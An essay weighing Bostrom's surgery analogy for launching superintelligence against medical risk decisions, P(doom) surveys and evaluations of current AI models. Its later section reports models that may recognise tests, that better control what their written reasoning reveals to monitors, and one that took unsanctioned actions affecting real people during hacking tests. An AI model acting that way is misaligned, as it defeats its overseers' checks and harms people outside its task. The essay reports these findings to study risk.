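Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, people die waiting for a launch that is hardly any safer. If it is very fast, there is soon little risk left to remove. Long delays make sense between these extremes, when progress is slow but still worth waiting for. When the initial risk is very high, even slow progress can justify decades of delay, and if there is no progress at all, the best choice in the model may be never to launch.

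So pessimism about safety research can be a reason to launch sooner. In this model, someone who thinks the risk is 50% and that researchers will reduce it by only 1% a year should launch immediately. A surgeon in that position would more likely look for another treatment, but the only options in the model are to operate now or later.

The assumed death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people die in the first year. The true figure is about 0.8%, because most people are not yet old. Using 0.8% before launch raises the best delay in the earlier example from eight months to about eleven years, with a risk at launch of about 6%. The best delay would actually be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The correction also matters less once Bostrom includes discounting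 and assumes that life after launch is twice as good, which gives people another reason to hurry. In that version, the best delay rises from zero to a little over two years.

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder as a forerunner. Binder weighed the risk of launching AI against the continuing risk that something else would destroy humanity, rather than against ordinary deaths. This background extinction risk is much lower than a person's risk of dying, so the same reasoning calls for a much safer launch. If other threats had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and the launch risk fell by 10% a year, it would be best to wait until the launch risk was about 1%.

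### Moving quickly, then pausing

The simple model assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions in his later model, which has one phase before anyone can build the system and another when the system exists but its developers have not yet deployed it widely.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the second phase, a change he calls a "safety windfall". Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (about three and a half months), by 25% over the following year, by 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and by 2% a year after that.

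In many of these scenarios, the best pause lasts either 0.3 or 1.3 years. Bostrom assumes that progress in safety research slows down at those points, so the precise lengths reflect his assumptions rather than measurements. The more robust point is that if research is most productive just after the system exists, a month of delay then is worth more than a month of delay now.

This reasoning is behind Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause. In one scenario, the system would normally arrive in five years, the initial risk is 20%, and research reduces it by 10% a year until then. If people could choose when the system arrived, the best choice in the model would be to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The table shows the risk at launch with and without the pause, calculated from his rates.

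| When the system arrives | Risk if nobody pauses | Risk after the best pause |
|---|---|---|
| In five years | 12% | 8% (after 0.3 years) |
| Immediately | 20% | 10% (after 1.3 years) |

If the pause happens, moving faster brings the launch forward by about four years and raises the risk slightly. If the pause does not happen, the risk is 20% instead of 12%. Hurrying therefore makes the plan depend much more on being able to stop. A commenter on Bostrom's post called this "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the street-racing film. In the analogy, the driver accelerates towards a cliff and pulls the handbrake at the last second.

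### What tests add

Doctors scan aneurysm patients and operate when the results call for it, instead of waiting a fixed period. Bostrom similarly concludes that AI developers should choose a policy for responding to evidence rather than set a launch date.

In his testing model, a new system's risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and nobody knows which. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. A system's chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time.

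Suppose such a system existed today. In the first of Bostrom's scenarios, developers without tests would do best to launch after 3.9 years, with an average risk of 22.9%. With tests, they would launch the safest systems after an average of 1.4 years and the most dangerous after 8.9, and the average risk would fall to 20.6%. In another scenario, though, tests raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9% and bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2. Developers accept the higher risk because good test results let them launch sooner.

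The improvement is modest partly because the tests are weak. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. An ultrasound scan gives a doctor much more information, because it measures the width of the aneurysm, and trials have shown how patients fare below a given width. Real AI tests may be less reliable than Bostrom's, because a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

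He also notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers respond to them. In the aneurysm trials, doctors had set the threshold at 5.5 cm before they enrolled anyone. An AI company without a similar threshold would have to decide what counts as a bad result after it had already spent heavily on the system, with competitors close behind.

### Many launches instead of one

Bostrom's models cover only a single launch, but companies release one AI system after another, and a risk that seems tolerable once may not be if they take it repeatedly.

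*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, and thinks advanced AI might save humanity from many other dangers it would otherwise face. Häggström thinks the current risk is far higher than 2%. He also warns against applying the figure to each release separately. If a company may take a 2% risk with one model, it can presumably take the same risk with the next, and so can its competitors.

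If each release independently has a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity's chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ.

| Releases | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 50 | 64% |

After 35 releases, extinction is more likely than survival. To keep the total risk at 2%, the risk from each release would have to be about 1 in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that each release brings a new, independent risk, which may be too pessimistic. If the 2% reflected uncertainty about whether a whole family of models was dangerous, then surviving the first release would be good evidence that similar models were safe, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But companies release new models because they can do more than the old ones, so a safe record with weaker models is weaker evidence that stronger ones are safe, and the risk per release could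 also rise.

Doctors track the accumulating risk of treatments given in repeated doses, such as natalizumab. AI companies could similarly set a limit on the total risk from the whole series of releases, although they would have to agree on how to divide that limit among themselves.

Repeated releases also divide the benefit. A 2% risk might be worth taking for a system that could cure ageing, but it would be much harder to justify for a model only slightly better at writing software. Each release has to be worth its own additional risk, and the promise of 1,400 years of life cannot justify all of them.

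### How a pause could backfire

The case for waiting has so far assumed that a pause goes as planned. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

People who pause AI development too early may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If campaigners warn of disaster and none follows, the public may stop listening. Development may also continue elsewhere during a pause, in secret or in less cooperative countries. A pause that exempted national security could move the work into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

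A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving, developers might make a sudden leap in capability when the pause ended, and society would have had less time to get used to weaker systems. During the pause, people would remain exposed to existing AI and to other threats that better AI might have reduced.

A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Officials might likewise find a reason to delay each time the launch date arrived. Enforcing a worldwide ban could also require powerful institutions, which might later become oppressive.

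One LessWrong commenter replied that many of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop research on algorithms and last until there was broad agreement to end it. The commenter also argued that governments already control nuclear material without global tyranny, and that large data centres should be no harder to control.

The reply shows that a well-designed pause could avoid many of the problems, but governments can only attempt a pause, and some attempts will fail. The aneurysm researchers dealt with a similar difficulty by analysing their results by *intention to treat*, counting every patient in their assigned group even if they never received the planned treatment. The same method would count failed pauses among the results of a policy of pausing, and cases in which developers move quickly and never pause among the results of Bostrom's policy of moving quickly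 and then pausing. Bostrom's list of harms cannot show which policy is safer, because he gives no probabilities for them.

The harms also depend on who does the pausing. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its head start for extra safety work, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. Government moratoriums and international bans could last longer, but they carry more of the dangers he lists. He also suggests that if neither the United States nor China were ahead, the two could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

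A leading developer may not have a large enough lead to take the pause that Bostrom's model recommends. He writes that any current lead is "measured in a small number of months", whereas the best pause in many of his scenarios is 1.3 years. A company might be able to pause alone for the first few months, when safety progress is rapid, but it would need its competitors, or their governments, to agree to a longer pause.

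## Whether humanity has a fatal condition and whether other treatments exist

How long a patient can safely wait depends on how ill they are. Bostrom's heart patient is close to death, but in the case of superintelligence it is less clear who the patient is or how ill they are.

### Three possible patients

The patient could be the human species, each person now alive, or only the people who are gravely ill today.

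| Possible patient | Outlook without superintelligence | Risk in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| The human species | No known end | Perhaps 0.1% from causes other than AI |
| The average person alive | About 40 more years | About 0.8% |
| People who are gravely ill | Months | Most will die |

Humanity has no terminal diagnosis. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are unlikely to destroy it in any one century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years. He estimates a one-in-six chance of extinction or some other permanent catastrophe over the century, mostly from dangers that people create. AI accounts for more than half of that total. The remaining dangers, such as engineered pandemics, add up to less than 10% over the century, or just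 under 0.1% a year. These figures are Ord's judgement, and nobody can measure the true risks.

Bostrom argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, dangers he expects to grow. Even so, doctors would rarely recommend a very dangerous operation for a disease with a 0.1% yearly risk of death. In the ADAM trial, men with small aneurysms had a 0.6% yearly risk of rupture, and immediate surgery did not improve their survival.

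Each person now alive will die, but on average not for decades. Bostrom gives the heart patient "several more months" and the average person 40 years, which is 80 times as long if the patient has six months. He does not discuss how this difference affects the analogy.

By one measure, it doesn't matter whether humanity has a fatal condition, because the break-even risk depends only on the ratio of remaining life with treatment to remaining life without it. Surgery that extends the heart patient's remaining life from six months to ten years multiplies it by 20, whereas superintelligence would multiply the average person's by 35. The average person could therefore accept slightly more risk.

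The difference matters once people care more about the near future. A 3% discount rate cuts the average person's break-even risk from 97% to 44%, but lowers the heart patient's only from 95% to 94%, because the patient has so little time left to lose. Someone with 40 years left is risking most of an ordinary adult life, and also has time to see whether a better treatment becomes available.

Only the gravely ill closely resemble the heart patient. Fewer than one person in 100 has less than a year to live, and many of them will die suddenly without ever being patients. The gravely ill have the most reason to want an early launch, but it would help them only if cures followed very quickly. Among patients with a constant risk of death and an average of six months to live, 14% would be alive after a year and about 0.25% after three years.

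### Risks for people who are well

In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human-to-human heart transplant. The patient, Louis Washkansky, was dying of heart failure and lived for 18 days after the operation. In his memoir *One Life*, Barnard explained why the decision is not difficult for a dying man. If a lion chases you to the bank of a river full of crocodiles, you will jump in and try to swim across, but "you would never accept such odds if there were no lion".

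Bostrom compares death to a lion behind everyone, but for the average person the lion is 40 years away. Doctors tolerate more risk when an illness is severe and can be very cautious with people who are well.

Living kidney donors are healthy people who have major surgery for someone else's benefit. Segev and colleagues found that 25 of some 80,000 American donors died within 90 days of surgery between 1994 and 2009, a rate of 3.1 per 10,000, according to *One size does not fit all*. Among non-donors who have a kidney removed, usually because it is diseased, about 260 per 10,000 die. Much of the gap arises because these patients are less healthy than donors, whom surgeons choose partly for their good health.

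Kidney donation has since become safer. Massie (2024), in *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors*, reports five deaths among 58,656 donors in 2013–22, or 0.9 per 10,000. *Increasing the Supply of Kidneys for Transplantation* compares the risk of donating to the risk of liposuction or scuba diving, and notes that the public, regulators and doctors in every country have found it acceptable. Donors get no medical benefit, so their death rate shows how much risk doctors will accept for a patient with nothing to gain physically. The average person in Bostrom's argument has a great deal to gain, and could reasonably accept more risk.

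Vaccines benefit healthy people, although most recipients would never have become seriously ill. In August 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. Some infants then developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US public health agency CDC, puts the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Almost all children recover if treated promptly. Even so, government advisers stopped recommending the vaccine in October 1999, partly because American doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving children fluids to drink. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

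Many parents elsewhere could not count on that care. Rotavirus was linked to about 453,000 deaths worldwide in 2008 (*Safety study of live, oral human rotavirus vaccine*). With roughly 135 million births a year, that is about 34 deaths for every 10,000 children. Even if RotaShield had prevented only half of those deaths and every extra bowel obstruction had been fatal, it would have saved at least eight children for each one it killed. New vaccines took another eight years to reach the market (*Rotavirus Vaccines*). They cause only one or two extra obstructions per 100,000 infants (*Childhood Intussusception*) and remain in use.

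Bostrom could fairly cite RotaShield as a warning. Withdrawing it made sense for American children, who had a good alternative, but a vaccine with the same risk could have saved many children who had none.

People with an unruptured brain *arteriovenous malformation* (AVM) are more like the average person in Bostrom's models. An AVM is a tangle of abnormal blood vessels. It may cause no trouble for decades, but it can bleed at any time and cause a disabling or fatal stroke. Doctors can cut the AVM out, block its vessels from the inside or treat it with focused radiation.

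In the ARUBA trial, researchers randomly assigned 226 adults either to have their AVM treated in one or more of these ways or to receive only drugs for their symptoms. The trial's safety board halted enrolment in 2013 because the treated group was doing much worse. *Medical management with interventional therapy versus medical management alone* (Mohr, Overbey and colleagues, 2020) gives the final results. After an average of just over four years, 41 of the 116 people in the treatment group had died or had a stroke, compared with 15 of the 110 in the other group. Most of these were strokes. Six people died, four of them in the treatment group. Treatment itself seems to have caused much of the harm, because among patients who had a stroke or died after starting treatment, the median time since their latest procedure was one day.

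Many neurosurgeons dispute the result of the ARUBA trial. In *Interventional Treatment vs Conservative Management of Unruptured Brain Arteriovenous Malformations*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 1,770 patients in China and adjusted their records statistically to imitate a randomised trial. They estimated that 96% of patients who had prompt treatment would go five years without a bleed, compared with 89% of those who did not have it. They call ARUBA an outlier because its treated patients fared worse than those in almost every other study, and they suspect that many of ARUBA's patients received treatments that could not cure them. Doctors in ARUBA confirmed that the AVM was gone in fewer than half of the patients they treated.

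The Chinese study has its own weaknesses. Doctors chose whom to treat, and simpler AVMs were more likely to be treated, so the result depends on the statistical adjustment. Its main measure covered only bleeding and deaths from the AVM, while ARUBA also included strokes from blocked vessels, which treatment can cause.

Part of the disagreement is about time. Half of the Chinese patients were 26 or younger. Without treatment, about 2.4% of patients had a bleed each year, and at that rate half would have one within 28 years. A four-year trial records most of the harm from treatment but only a small part of the benefit. This supports Bostrom's point that a small risk can become a large one over a lifetime. But it also shows how hard it is to decide whether to operate on someone who feels well, even when doctors can count the bleeds and strokes.

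### Preventive surgery for inherited cancer

The best medical precedent for Bostrom's argument is probably surgery on healthy people who have inherited a high risk of cancer. They may have decades to live, yet they accept immediate danger and permanent loss to avoid an early death.

People with familial adenomatous polyposis grow hundreds or thousands of polyps in the bowel. Almost all people with the condition will develop colon cancer, at an average age of 39, so doctors recommend removing the colon first, as *Costs of Cancer Prevention* explains. Multiple endocrine neoplasia type 2 causes thyroid cancer. Doctors also agree on removing the thyroid from people with this condition, according to *Adolescents and young adults with germline CDH1 variants*. Surgeons often operate in childhood.

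Removing the stomach is a more drastic step. Some harmful variants of the *CDH1* gene can cause a stomach cancer that spreads through the stomach wall without forming an obvious lump. Doctors often miss it when they examine the stomach with a camera and take samples. International guidelines therefore recommend that many carriers have the whole stomach removed, usually between the ages of 20 and 30. At experienced centres, about 1% of patients or fewer die from the operation, but survivors must live without a stomach. *Surgery for Hereditary Diffuse Gastric Cancer* reports that 13 of the 43 carriers in one group declined surgery.

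The break-even formula shows why the operation can make sense. Take a 25-year-old who would normally live another 55 years but has a 70% chance of dying of stomach cancer at 40. Without surgery, this person would live another 27 years on average. If surgery removed the cancer risk, it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of dying from the operation was below 51%.

Until recently, doctors put the risk of cancer above 70% in all affected families and recommended surgery to every carrier, according to *Case Series of 11 CDH1 Families (47 Carriers)*. Those estimates came largely from families that doctors had noticed because so many members had cancer, and the figure fell when researchers studied carriers more widely. *Bilateral Prophylactic and Contralateral Risk‐Reducing Mastectomy* cites a recent estimate that 10% of male carriers and 6.5% of female carriers will develop advanced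 stomach cancer by the age of 80. At a 10% risk of cancer, the 25-year-old's break-even risk of death from surgery drops from 51% to 7%, before counting the burden of living without a stomach. Doctors now offer some families a choice between surgery and regular examinations.

Pathologists also discovered that having the disease does not always mean dying of it. In the group of 43 carriers, surgeons removed 19 stomachs that had looked normal in every test, and 18 of them contained tiny cancers. If nearly all carriers have such cancers but only about one in ten develops advanced cancer, most of the tiny cancers must remain harmless for decades.

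Preventive stomach removal is a counterexample to the claim that healthy people with decades to live should never accept a serious operation, but it does not show how much risk of death they should accept. Surgeons have never had to decide whether to offer it at a 20% death rate. The actual 1% rate reflects how safe the operation is and is weak evidence of the highest risk they would tolerate. A defender of Bostrom can therefore argue that medicine has no rule against taking much larger risks with healthy people. In practice, however, doctors do not take such risks, and they became less willing to remove stomachs as soon as the danger of leaving them in place looked smaller.

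### Whether ageing is a disease

Bostrom has argued for two decades that people underrate the harm of ageing because they are used to it. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2005), a dragon demands thousands of people to eat every day. The kingdom cannot defeat it, so its people learn to live with it. Officials organise trains to deliver the victims on time, and thinkers say that being eaten by the dragon is part of being human. When engineers propose a missile that could kill the dragon, many people object. The missile eventually works, and the king regrets that the kingdom did not start sooner.

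The dragon stands for ageing, and the fable makes a good case that people can mistake their familiarity with ageing for wisdom about it. If a new infection killed as many people as ageing does, governments would treat it as an emergency. The fable is less helpful on superintelligence, because the missile cannot wipe out the kingdom. A stray test missile hits a hospital and kills patients and staff, but everyone else survives and the engineers try again. The fable therefore supports spending much more on research into ageing, but it does not show that the kingdom should use a weapon that might kill everyone in it.

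Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether ageing counts as a disease. Christopher Boorse defined disease in the 1970s as a part of the body working less well than is typical for the person's species, sex and age. By that standard, an 80-year-old with arteries typical for that age is healthy. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan has argued that ageing resembles other diseases in the ways that matter, since it damages the body and causes suffering, and that being universal does not make it natural or good. An awkward consequence of Boorse's definition is that dementia in people over 80 would no longer be a disease if everyone that age had it.

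Other writers focus less on the definition than on how long a life a person can reasonably ask for. Daniel Callahan argued in *Setting Limits* (1987) that people can complete a natural lifespan by their late seventies or early eighties, and that medicine should then concentrate on relieving suffering. In the related "fair innings" view, a person who dies young has missed a fair share of life, while someone who dies at 85 has not. Bostrom points out that this share presumably depends on how long people normally live, so if they usually lived to 500, a death at 85 would look like a terrible loss.

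The World Health Organization faced the question when it revised the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors and governments use to record illness and causes of death. The previous edition had a code for "senility", and the organisation planned to call the equivalent code "old age" in the new edition, ICD-11. The code was in a chapter of symptoms and signs, so even this version did not strictly make old age a disease. Some researchers on ageing welcomed the change because they hoped it would encourage the development of treatments. Many geriatricians and older people's groups objected that doctors would use the code to dismiss elderly patients without looking for a treatable cause. Shortly before ICD-11 came into effect in January 2022, the organisation renamed the code "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity", meaning the loss of physical and mental abilities. It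 kept a separate tag for marking a disease as related to ageing.

Whether ageing is classified as a disease matters in practice because drug companies usually seek approval to treat a named disease. The researcher Nir Barzilai and his colleagues designed a trial called TAME that would test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays several diseases of old age taken together. This design avoids asking the FDA to classify ageing itself as a disease.

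Whether ageing counts as a disease matters much less to the surgery analogy than the argument over it suggests. Bostrom needs only the claim that death at the end of a normal lifespan is a great loss and that something could prevent it, which someone can believe without calling ageing a disease. Calling it a disease also would not make it as urgent as heart failure, because the average person would still have 40 years left.

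### Other ways to a longer life

Doctors and patients accept the highest risks when no safer treatment will arrive in time. A treatment that is 20 years away can't help the heart patient, who has only months to live, but it could be very useful to humanity. At today's death rate, more than four-fifths of the people now alive would still be alive in 20 years. But more than a billion would have died, so any alternative to superintelligence that takes that long has to be good enough to justify the wait.

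The most direct alternative is research on ageing itself. Scientists have lengthened the lives of mice with drugs such as rapamycin, which doctors already use to prevent transplant rejection, but no trial has shown that a drug extends human life by slowing ageing. Average life expectancy worldwide rose by about six years between 2000 and 2019, mainly because fewer people died young.

Bostrom argues that a breakthrough in slowing aging could delay the best date to launch superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might do well to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because the wait would add no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. This reason to wait would apply as soon as people could foresee the breakthrough, since their life expectancy would already have risen. He thinks such a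 breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is several decades away.

A much smaller medical advance would also lengthen the best delay. In the earlier example from Bostrom's simplest timing model, with a 20% initial risk, the best delay was eight months. If medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, it would be about six and a half years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. Better medicine makes less difference in his more elaborate models. At a 3% discount rate, the best pause would lengthen only moderately even if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old when the system became available. By then, impatience is a stronger reason to launch than mortality, and most of the easy safety work is finished.

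AI could speed up research on ageing without being superintelligent. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has become a standard tool in biology, and it does not plan or pursue goals in the world. Bostrom thinks specialised systems might produce an important medical advance, but points out that new treatments must go through long trials and then reach billions of people. He also warns that specialised AI could help people make biological weapons.

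His point about trials also applies to superintelligence. In his models the death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds, but treatments would still have to be tested, manufactured and distributed. A superintelligence might do this far faster than people can, and might predict a drug's effects well enough to shorten trials. If it could not, many people would die between the launch and the cure, and superintelligence would have a smaller advantage over narrower AI than his models imply.

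Some researchers hope to build a system with broad scientific ability but no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a "Scientist AI" in 2025. One part would develop theories to explain the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers were. The system would not act to bring about an outcome. A scientist could ask it which molecule was most likely to repair damaged arteries, and people would decide what to do with the answer.

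In *An audacious singularity analogy*, the futurist David Wood (2025) thinks that this kind of system could resolve the conflict over pausing. He argues that people who expect AI to cure ageing will resist any attempt to slow it down unless they can see another way to get the cure. He compares the problem to climate change, where appeals for sacrifice achieved little, but cheap clean energy gives people a reason to switch. In a 2023 post, Wood described travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can give up, plunge in, look for a better place to cross, or build a bridge. Travellers with 40 years might have time for the last two options, unlike Barnard's man with the lion at his heels.

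Wood concedes that the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw, and that a lack of autonomy is no "silver bullet". A user could turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a program carry out each answer. Developers might also find that agents do research faster, because they can run experiments and learn from the results. Nobody has yet shown that either a non-agentic system or a superintelligence could cure ageing, but a patient choosing between two unproven treatments would normally try the one less likely to be fatal first, provided there was time to try the other later.

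Cryonics is a different kind of delay, in which companies cool the bodies or brains of people who have just died to very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can repair and revive them. Several hundred people are in storage and a few thousand more have signed up. Nobody has revived a person, or any other mammal, from this state, and the process may destroy the brain structures that hold memory and personality.

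If cryonics worked, though, people who died before the launch might still benefit from it. If everyone used cryonics and each person in storage had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best delay in the same example would rise from eight months to more than seven years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 9%. With a 5% chance of revival, the best delay would be about 13 months.

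Bostrom accepts that progress in cryonics would justify waiting longer, but replies that hardly anyone uses it. He is right about that, but the low uptake doesn't fit well with his models. A person who would accept a 61% chance of immediate death for a very long life should also be interested in cryonics, which costs money but offers a small chance of such a life with no risk of dying sooner. Most people who decline cryonics probably think it will not work, though some may want the extra centuries less than the models assume.

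## How well the risk and the benefit are known

When a heart surgeon tells a patient that about 2% of people die from bypass surgery, the figure comes from hospital records of how many patients had the operation and how many died soon afterwards. In the early bypass trials, 3.2% of patients died within 30 days. That figure is based on roughly 1,200 operations, so the true rate was probably between 2% and 4%. Surgeons can then adjust the rate for a particular patient's age and health.

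Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting deaths from past launches. Data on today's AI systems are a poor substitute for data on earlier patients, because these systems lack the abilities that would make a superintelligence so dangerous to launch. People who estimate P(doom) have to rely on surveys, theoretical models or their own judgement.

### Estimates of P(doom)

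In the largest survey, from late 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

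Other groups gave very different answers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times that of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports far higher figures from an audience at Harvard. Kauk asked 241 AI models the AI Impacts question.

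| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI models, 2026 | The same | 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | 40–60% |

The answer depends heavily on who is asked. The people at Harvard had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part in its survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculation about the distant future distracts from harms AI already does. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

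The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked a separate group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. It should not have been, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Many respondents probably had no settled figure in mind.

The AI models agreed much more closely than the researchers did, but their estimates are not independent of human opinion. Kauk notes that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and thinks the models are largely repeating what people have written. Individual experts differ even more than the surveys suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.9% from Roman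 Yampolskiy.

Some writers estimate the risk in steps instead of giving a single overall guess. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to an AI takeover by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He multiplied 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to get about 5%, and later raised his estimate to over 10%. This method lets critics see which steps they disagree about, but each probability is still a judgement. If both of the 40% figures were 80%, the result would be about 21%.

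Physicists faced a similar problem before the first nuclear test in 1945, but with a much better model. They worked out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it almost certainly could not. Häggström points out that they still called for more work in their report, citing the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". They could at least calculate how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, whereas nobody has an equation that predicts what a superintelligence would try to do.

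These estimates lead to opposite conclusions when compared with the break-even risks calculated earlier. A fairly cautious person, with a threshold of 18%, would accept a launch at the researchers' median and refuse it at the Harvard audience's. Someone unsure which estimate to believe should use the average, because the formula treats an even chance of a 5% or a 55% risk the same as a 30% risk. The researchers' mean of 16.2% is just below the cautious threshold, but that is largely a coincidence, because AI Impacts asked about AI in general, with no date, and included outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

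### What tests of current systems show

Developers can test their current AI systems but not a superintelligence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including *misalignment*, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

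METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a low risk as their best guess. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made the models safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

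A drug can likewise appear safe because the dose was too low to do much. That result is reassuring for the people who took it, but it is little evidence that a dose a hundred times larger would be safe. Bostrom's argument is about superintelligence, which corresponds to the larger dose.

Testers are also finding it harder to say how capable the models are. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for the results to establish an upper limit on its abilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

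Developers also monitor models while they work, often by having a second AI read the first one's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked how well this works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better able to control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning. Doctors usually get better at detecting a drug's side effects as they gain experience with it, but AI developers may find that monitoring, one of their best methods,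 gets worse as the systems become more dangerous.

Häggström goes further and calls testing circular, because a test is informative only if the model is not deceiving the testers, and whether it would deceive them is part of what they need to find out. This is a good objection to relying on a pass, but testers can learn from a failure without trusting the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs when the AISI tested its hacking skills. The AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were switched off.

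### Evidence for the benefit

The promised benefit is even less tested than the risk. Bostrom writes that regrown brain cells and restored arteries become "realistic and imminent" once superintelligence guides research. In support, he cites three works about future technology, including one of his own and one by Amodei. The 1,400-year figure comes from dividing one by a yearly death rate of 0.07%. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of 0.05–0.08%, so the same method could give anything from 1,250 to 2,000 years. The exact figure matters less than the assumption that doctors could give an 80-year-old the death rate of a 20-year-old, and no existing treatment comes close.

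AI has begun to help patients in more ordinary ways. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target and design a drug, rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Zuojun Xu and colleagues tested the drug in 71 patients and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 ml on the highest dose and fallen by 20 ml on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

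A psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, which chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, has gone further. Its owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. AI can also improve diagnosis. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI than with the usual method.

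The overall record of AI-discovered drugs is less striking. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but four of ten had succeeded in phase 2, which is about normal. AI seems to help chemists make molecules that people can tolerate, but there is little sign so far that it helps them choose molecules that work.

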